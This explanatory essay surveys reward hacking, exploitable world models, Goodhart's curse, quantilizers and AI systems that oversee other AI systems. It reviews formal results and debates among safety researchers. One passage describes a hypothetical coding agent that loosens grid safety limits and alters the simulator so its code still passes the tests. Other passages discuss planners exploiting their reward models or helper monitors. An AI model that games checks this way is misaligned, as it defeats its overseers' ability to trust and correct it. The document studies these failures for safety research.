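A guarantee that a reward is unhackable can be easy to satisfy if it covers few enough policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected reward is unhackable on a set of two policies: a reference policy and the policy that is best under the corrected reward. The proof doesn't cover any other policy an optimizer might reach.

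### World models that reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same idea to world models. Here the reward is correct, but the model gets the probabilities of the next states wrong. A model is exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite of their true order.

The central theorem is that, on the same kinds of large policy sets, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as they rank by their real values, or all the policies have the same value in either the model or reality. The earlier proof doesn't carry over directly, because a policy's value isn't a weighted sum of the model's probabilities. The new proof compares, at each policy, the direction of change that raises value fastest in the model with the one that raises it fastest in reality. If these directions differ anywhere, some small change to the policy raises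 its value in the model but lowers it in reality. The proof then shows that if the directions match throughout even a small region of policies, the ranking of all policies is the same in the model as in reality.

A model doesn't have to be accurate to rank policies correctly. In one example from the paper, the policies differ only in how often they take a certain action, and a model that mixes the true probabilities with 30% guesswork still ranks every policy correctly. But a model whose probabilities are off by a billionth can still be exploitable.

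For rewards, limiting the planner to a finite set of policies guaranteed that a useful unhackable proxy existed. The paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee a counterpart for world models. Its counterexample has three policies. One earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third always falls in between, whatever the world model predicts. Every model therefore ranks the three policies as reality does, which leaves nothing to exploit. The guarantee still fails, because it requires a model whose ranking differs from the real one without reversing any pair.

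An accurate enough model can still be safe on a finite set of plans. If any two of ten plans differ in true value by at least 2 points, a model whose errors are all below 1 point ranks them all correctly. This guarantee doesn't cover CEM and gradient search, because they can adjust a plan by arbitrarily small amounts and so compare plans with almost equal values.

The inevitability theorem supports the view that better predictors never eliminate exploitation entirely. But a reversed pair can be almost harmless, and the theorem doesn't show that a planner will find one or that more search makes this more likely.

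### The safe horizon

To set aside negligible reversals, the paper defines a model as *ε-exploitable* if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. (This ε is a tolerance chosen by the developer, not an error.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and δ defined as before, no such pair exists if the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

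Suppose one policy scores more than ε higher than another in the model but more than ε lower in reality. The model's errors on the two policies then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error is larger than ε. The proof uses the simulation lemma to rule out an error that large up to the horizon H. The formula can't be improved without more information about the model, because beyond H there are models with the same δ that are ε-exploitable.

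With a tolerance of 1 point, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 is safe up to a horizon of 11, and one with δ = 0.0001 up to 101, so a hundredfold improvement in accuracy extends the safe horizon about tenfold. But a tolerance of 1 point is stricter over a long horizon, where the total reward can be larger. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible total, the safe horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

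| δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The definition of ε-exploitable can miss large losses. Suppose one policy's true return is 50 points higher than another's, but the model scores it 0.5 points lower. With a tolerance of 1, the pair doesn't count as ε-exploitable, even though a planner using the model would lose 50 points. This can't happen within the safe horizon, where the model's errors are at most ε and regret is therefore at most 2ε.

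Unlike the inevitability theorem, this result supports the view that better predictors solve the problem. A planner with unlimited search is safe within the horizon, and the horizon grows as the model improves. But δ is the model's worst error in any state. A model that assigns probability 1 to a single impossible event, such as a cube attaching to the robot's arm after a missed grasp, has a δ of 1. This reduces the safe horizon to 2 for a tolerance of 1 point, however accurate the model's other predictions are. Training a larger model may lower the average error without changing δ. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, which isn't true of a robot that moves continuously.

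### A perfect world model with the wrong objective

In all of these results for world models, the reward is correct. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the agent knows exactly what each policy would lead to but optimizes an imperfect proxy for what its designer wants.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment usually does little harm. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and stays there. But a highly capable robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange its surroundings in ways nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases. They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophic performance.

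Their simplest case illustrates the limit. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible in the agent's environment. We can then imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a billion groups. The environment allows only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will bring about the outcome that the proxy rates highest in that group, so for the result to be safe half the time, the proxy has to rate a safe outcome highest in about half the groups. Raising the chance of a safe outcome from 1% to 50% takes about 2.3 bits of information per group, or about 290 megabytes in total.

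Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They estimate that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to describe millions or billions of them. In the simple case, though, the total would be about 1.1 gigabytes even if only one outcome in a million were safe. Safe outcomes would have to be vastly rarer than that for the total to reach Marklund and colleagues' estimate.

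The theorem also assumes that learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about any other, much like the theory of preference data described earlier. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into clusters of equal value, but argue that clustering wouldn't help much because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Features shared by many outcomes could greatly reduce the information required, as with preference data.

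The result supports the view that the problem persists. Improving the world model without improving the objective could even make the outcome worse, because the agent does harm as a result of predicting the consequences of its actions so well. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid under a proxy objective that penalizes outages and rewards passing simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Both steps require it to understand how the grid and the tests work.

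Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. They penalize the agent for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. If some of those policies are truly better than others, a proxy can contain arbitrarily little information and still let the agent do better than an uninformed one at some level of optimization. They call this Goldilocks' law, but the proof doesn't show how to find that level. All of their results assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance. They suggest that an agent could avoid some of the danger by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and updating the objective as it acts.

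## The dispute over advanced AI systems

Writers on AI safety were arguing about optimizers and imperfect predictors before most of the robot and language-model experiments described so far. They had in mind future AI systems far more capable than any in those experiments. Some argued that such a system would find the flaws in whatever it was optimizing. Others answered that learned models keep getting more accurate, or that developers shouldn't build systems that search for the highest-rated plan at all.

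### Goodhart's curse

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an undated article, describes an AI system with a learned estimate of what people value. Even if the estimate is right on average, the system will favour outcomes where the estimate is too high. A more powerful system considers more outcomes, so it can find smaller flaws.

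One example in the article has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, but the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time.

Making every estimate ten times more accurate cuts that figure to under 1%. Offering 5,000 actions of each kind instead of five raises it back above 99%, but reducing the errors by another 35% brings it below 1% again. With bell-curve errors like these, a modest gain in accuracy offsets a much wider search.

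The article's greater concern is an error that better prediction can't remove. It distinguishes between what people truly value, the formal target that designers give the system, and the system's current estimate of that target. As the system learns, its estimate gets closer to the target, which leaves fewer errors in the estimate to exploit. But learning doesn't bring the target any closer to what people value.

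Suppose designers define human values by reference to the human brain, and get the definition wrong. While the system knows little about brains, it treats people's behaviour as evidence of those values, so it leaves a cat alone when somebody objects. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain that feeding people heroin is the best outcome under the definition. Objections then give it no new information, so people lose the protection that its uncertainty had provided.

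This story holds only if nobody can correct the definition. It is also partly consistent with the opposing view, since better prediction does remove one class of errors. According to Arbital, nobody had yet stated convincingly when the curse applies. For instance, if predicted and true values follow correlated bell curves, the highest-rated option is still the best choice. Thomas and Kwa's theorems about heavy-tailed errors later supplied some of the missing conditions.

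Scott Garrabrant, who had pointed out that exception, sorted the ways a measure can fail into four kinds in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, posted on LessWrong in December 2017. Two are selection for noise and selection of unusual options that the predictor fits badly. In the third, someone raises the measure without affecting the goal, as when they hold a thermometer over a candle and the reading rises but the room stays cold. In the fourth, someone with a different goal games the measure.

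Garrabrant's example for unusual options amounts to points inside a circle centred at zero. A point's horizontal position is its predicted value and its vertical position is its true value, and most points lie near the rising diagonal. When there are only a few points, the one with the highest predicted value usually has a high true value too. With a vast number of points, the highest prediction lies at the circle's right-hand edge, where the true value is about zero.

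### A small error in the target

In *Optimization Amplifies*, posted in June 2018, Garrabrant argued that optimization makes improbable events likely and small errors important. A single draw from a bell curve has about a 0.003% chance of landing more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly will.

In Garrabrant's second example, a chooser looks at random numbers between 0 and 1 and takes the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the choice comes from the upper end about 51% of the time. Replacing 0.499 with 0.501 reverses those odds, so the change hardly affects a weak search. With 10,000 numbers, the choice is almost always near 1 when the reference point is 0.499 and near 0 when it is 0.501. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization calls for something closer to a mathematician's precision, though he thinks certainty is too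 much to ask for.

The example shows less than it seems to, because the wrong choice is almost as good as the right one. If the true goal is to be far from 0.501, the best choice is 0, at a distance of 0.501. The slightly wrong target leads to 1, at a distance of 0.499. The choice flips, but the loss is only 0.4%, because the two targets' scores for any number differ by at most 0.002. An error that is small on average can do serious harm only if it is large somewhere.

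Garrabrant contrasts AI safety with a puzzle about numbers. The number 82,000 is written with only 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to 5. Nobody knows of a number above 1 for which this is true in every base from 2 to 6, and a rough probability argument suggests that none exists. He would stake the world on that argument, but not on a similar one about an AI system. One reader objected that some claims about AI might resemble the claim about numbers, since even a superintelligence can't find a number that doesn't exist. Likewise, a stronger search can find rare flaws only if they exist.

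### Disappointment and disaster

Gordon Worley was more pessimistic in 2019. *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that if people select AI systems by an observable measure that doesn't exactly match what they want, enough optimization will make the two diverge. Worley applied this argument to most proposals for making AI systems act on human values, including those that infer the values from people's behaviour.

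Readers accepted the optimizer's curse but doubted that it led to disaster. One pointed out that when some options are better than others, a person who optimizes will be disappointed but will still do better on average than one who doesn't. Another said that the curse also applies to buying apples, so it doesn't by itself show that a method will fail catastrophically. Worley answered that he expected AI to become superhuman too quickly for people to notice and correct a growing error.

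The first reader's claim holds for the earlier pool of varied plans, but not for a pool that contains rare traps. The second objection depends on how fast AI advances, which can't be determined from the statistics of selection.

### Faces that look real

By 2022, neural networks could generate realistic photographs of people who didn't exist, and Katja Grace used this ability to argue for optimism in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She was responding to an older argument that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet face generators almost never leave out the nose. She recalled once seeing a generated face made of neon green goo, but the eight faces she showed, which she hadn't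 picked for quality, were meant to illustrate how reliable the generators usually are.

People who write down their values from memory can leave out a component. A model that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and Grace expected these to shrink with more data. She also couldn't think of a slight difference from human values that would be catastrophic. She thought an AI system that learned her values as well as these networks learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

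Critics replied that a face generator samples images like those in its training data, so it rarely produces the strange images on which a learned model goes wrong. A planner looking for the best outcome is more like a search for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like. When researchers have altered an image to maximize a classifier's score for "dog", the results have been grotesque.

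Defenders of the analogy answered that modern image generators don't work by maximizing such a score, and that a face generator still produces an ordinary face when given its most probable random input. But the most typical face needn't be the one a detector rates highest, just as the most typical essay isn't the best one. In the translation experiments, too, an empty text often received a model's highest score, even though the model would almost never have produced it when sampled.

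The way these generators learn complicates both sides' use of them. The network behind Grace's examples trained against a second network, which learned to tell real photographs from generated ones. The generator was therefore optimizing against a learned model, and the faces came out well. But the second network kept learning from the generator's latest output. One critic predicted that the faces would turn strange if the second network stopped learning while the generator continued. If so, the example supports repeated retraining more than accuracy alone. Retraining on RP1's failures similarly improved robot plans.

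### Declining to search for the top rating

Both sides of that exchange agreed that the danger comes from maximizing a score, which suggests building systems that don't. In November 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued for this in a series of LessWrong posts, including *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. Turner criticized designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another part, the grader, rates them. If developers want diamonds, they train the first part to find plans that the grader predicts will yield many diamonds. If the training works, the first part looks for plans with high ratings, and a plan that the grader mistakenly rates highly meets that goal as well as one that makes diamonds.

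An earlier proposal, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, keeps the grader but weakens the search by picking at random from, say, the top-rated 1% of ordinary plans. This makes it at most a hundred times more likely to pick any given kind of bad plan than if it picked at random from all ordinary plans, because even if every such plan reaches the top 1%, that group is a hundredth of the size. The limit holds no matter how many plans the system examines.

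The table below shows how much true value this loses in the earlier pools of varied plans. Each cell gives the average true value of the plan chosen from a million. The traps are again worth 20 points but rated at 150.

| Pool | Highest-rated plan | Random pick from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No traps | 93.5 | 73.8 |
| One trap in every thousand plans | 20.0 | 68.7 |

Caution lowers the score by nearly 20 points when the pool has no traps, but raises it by almost 49 when it does. Worley doubted that, without substantial optimization, a system could do better than picking at random, but a random pick from the pool without traps scores only 50 points. A more serious problem is that the protection weakens with repeated use. Over two decisions in a row, a given pair of actions can become up to 10,000 times more common.

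Developers might not accept the cautious method's loss of performance, which grows as predictors improve and traps become rarer, even as the method prevents less harm. Arbital's article also warns that if a system is so cautious that it hardly acts, its programmers may switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and optimization would then steer toward the unsafe ones among them.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

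In March 2023, the research organisation FAR AI published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, written by researchers involved in the attacks on KataGo. It argues that most plans for controlling an advanced AI system rely on helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check it. If the main system can exploit its helper, the plan fails, even if the main system is safe from attack.

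The risk depends on how much the main system gains by exploiting the helper and how easily it can do so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives subjective ratings of this risk. It rates the risk high when the helper supplies the training reward, because training then rewards fooling the helper. It rates the risk lower when the helper only inspects a finished system, though some pressure remains because developers who change their training after a bad inspection are selecting for systems that pass. Imitating human examples also gets a low-to-medium rating, but the paper notes that imitation reaches only about human performance.

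The researchers knew of no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Go should have favoured defence, because Go programs are trained to beat opponents. Making a system more resistant to attack also tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. One of the most robust image classifiers of 2022 labelled 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, which ordinary classifiers had achieved four years earlier.

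The article accepts that better systems could be safe. It acknowledges that greater capability often improves robustness, and that today's failures may simply reflect incompetence that more intelligent systems will outgrow. It also compares the problem to cryptography, where attackers broke one cipher after another for centuries until designers found methods that have withstood decades of expert attack. Advanced AI could help researchers find an equally durable defence, though it would help attackers too.

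Cryptography favours the defender because each small increase in a cipher designer's effort multiplies the attacker's work enormously. In Howe and colleagues' tests on language models, however, doubling the defender's effort less than doubled the attacker's work. A defence that scales as well as a cipher would probably need a new method, and more of the same training might not be enough.

### When planner and predictor improve together

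In an advanced AI system, the planner and the predictor may be parts of one network, or two networks trained with similar methods and computing power. They might therefore improve together, and exploitation might get no worse. Some results fit this. In direct preference optimization, where one network does both jobs, the largest policy declined least, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments a larger policy didn't exploit its reward model any sooner than a smaller one.

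It isn't enough for predictors to improve alongside search, because the two may need to improve at very different rates to keep exploitation from growing. The table shows how much a predictor has to improve to offset a tenfold increase in search.

| Kind of error | Improvement needed for ten times more search |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, starting from a million options | typical error falls by about 8% |
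| Power law, with the cubic tail used earlier | typical error falls by about 54% |
| Rare traps | traps become ten times rarer |

Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power halves the typical error and also allows ten times more search. With Gaussian errors, six such increases reduce the planner's overestimate of its chosen plan to about 2% of its starting level. With power-law errors, the largest error grows by about 8% each time and is 56% larger after six increases. If each increase only halves the number of traps per million plans, the planner comes across five times as many traps each time. Greater accuracy therefore outweighs the extra search only in the Gaussian case.

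Search may not grow as fast as computing power, because a larger predictor takes more computation per plan. If a developer has a hundred times as much computing power but its predictor needs ten times as much computation per plan, it can examine only ten times as many plans. But counting only the plans examined per decision can understate the amount of search, as it did for RP1, which did most of its searching during training.

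Predictors also need information that computing power can't supply, such as human comparisons of answers, and the number of comparisons needed may grow as fast as the number of answers searched. If designers have specified the wrong target, improving the predictor won't correct it, however quickly the predictor improves.

### Planners that know their predictor's weaknesses

A planner that is capable enough might learn where its predictor goes wrong. FAR AI's article discusses this for *iterated distillation and amplification*, a method in which a model answers a hard question by asking copies of itself easier questions, and a new model then learns to imitate the combined answer. The model has a reason to avoid questions that its copies would get wrong, but knowing which questions those are would also make it good at exploiting the copies. One bad answer could then spread to all the answers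 that depend on it.

Which of these happens depends on the planner's goal. Suppose a predictor rates plan A at 100 and plan B at 80. The planner has learned that nine in ten plans like A are really worth only 20, while ratings for plans like B are reliable. If its goal is the best real outcome, it chooses B, because it expects only 28 points from A. If it aims for a high rating, it chooses A and can use what it has learned to look for more overrated plans.

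A planner that aims for good outcomes still has to identify which ratings are unreliable. That judgment is another prediction, and Arbital's article argues that a wide search will favour plans whose uncertainty the system has underestimated. Tian and colleagues found a similar problem in robots, where signals from the world model barely distinguished plans that worked from plans that failed.

A planner needs to know less to exploit its predictor's errors than to avoid them. Training that rewards high ratings can teach the planner to exploit an error it has no way of recognising, as happened with RP1's missed grasps.
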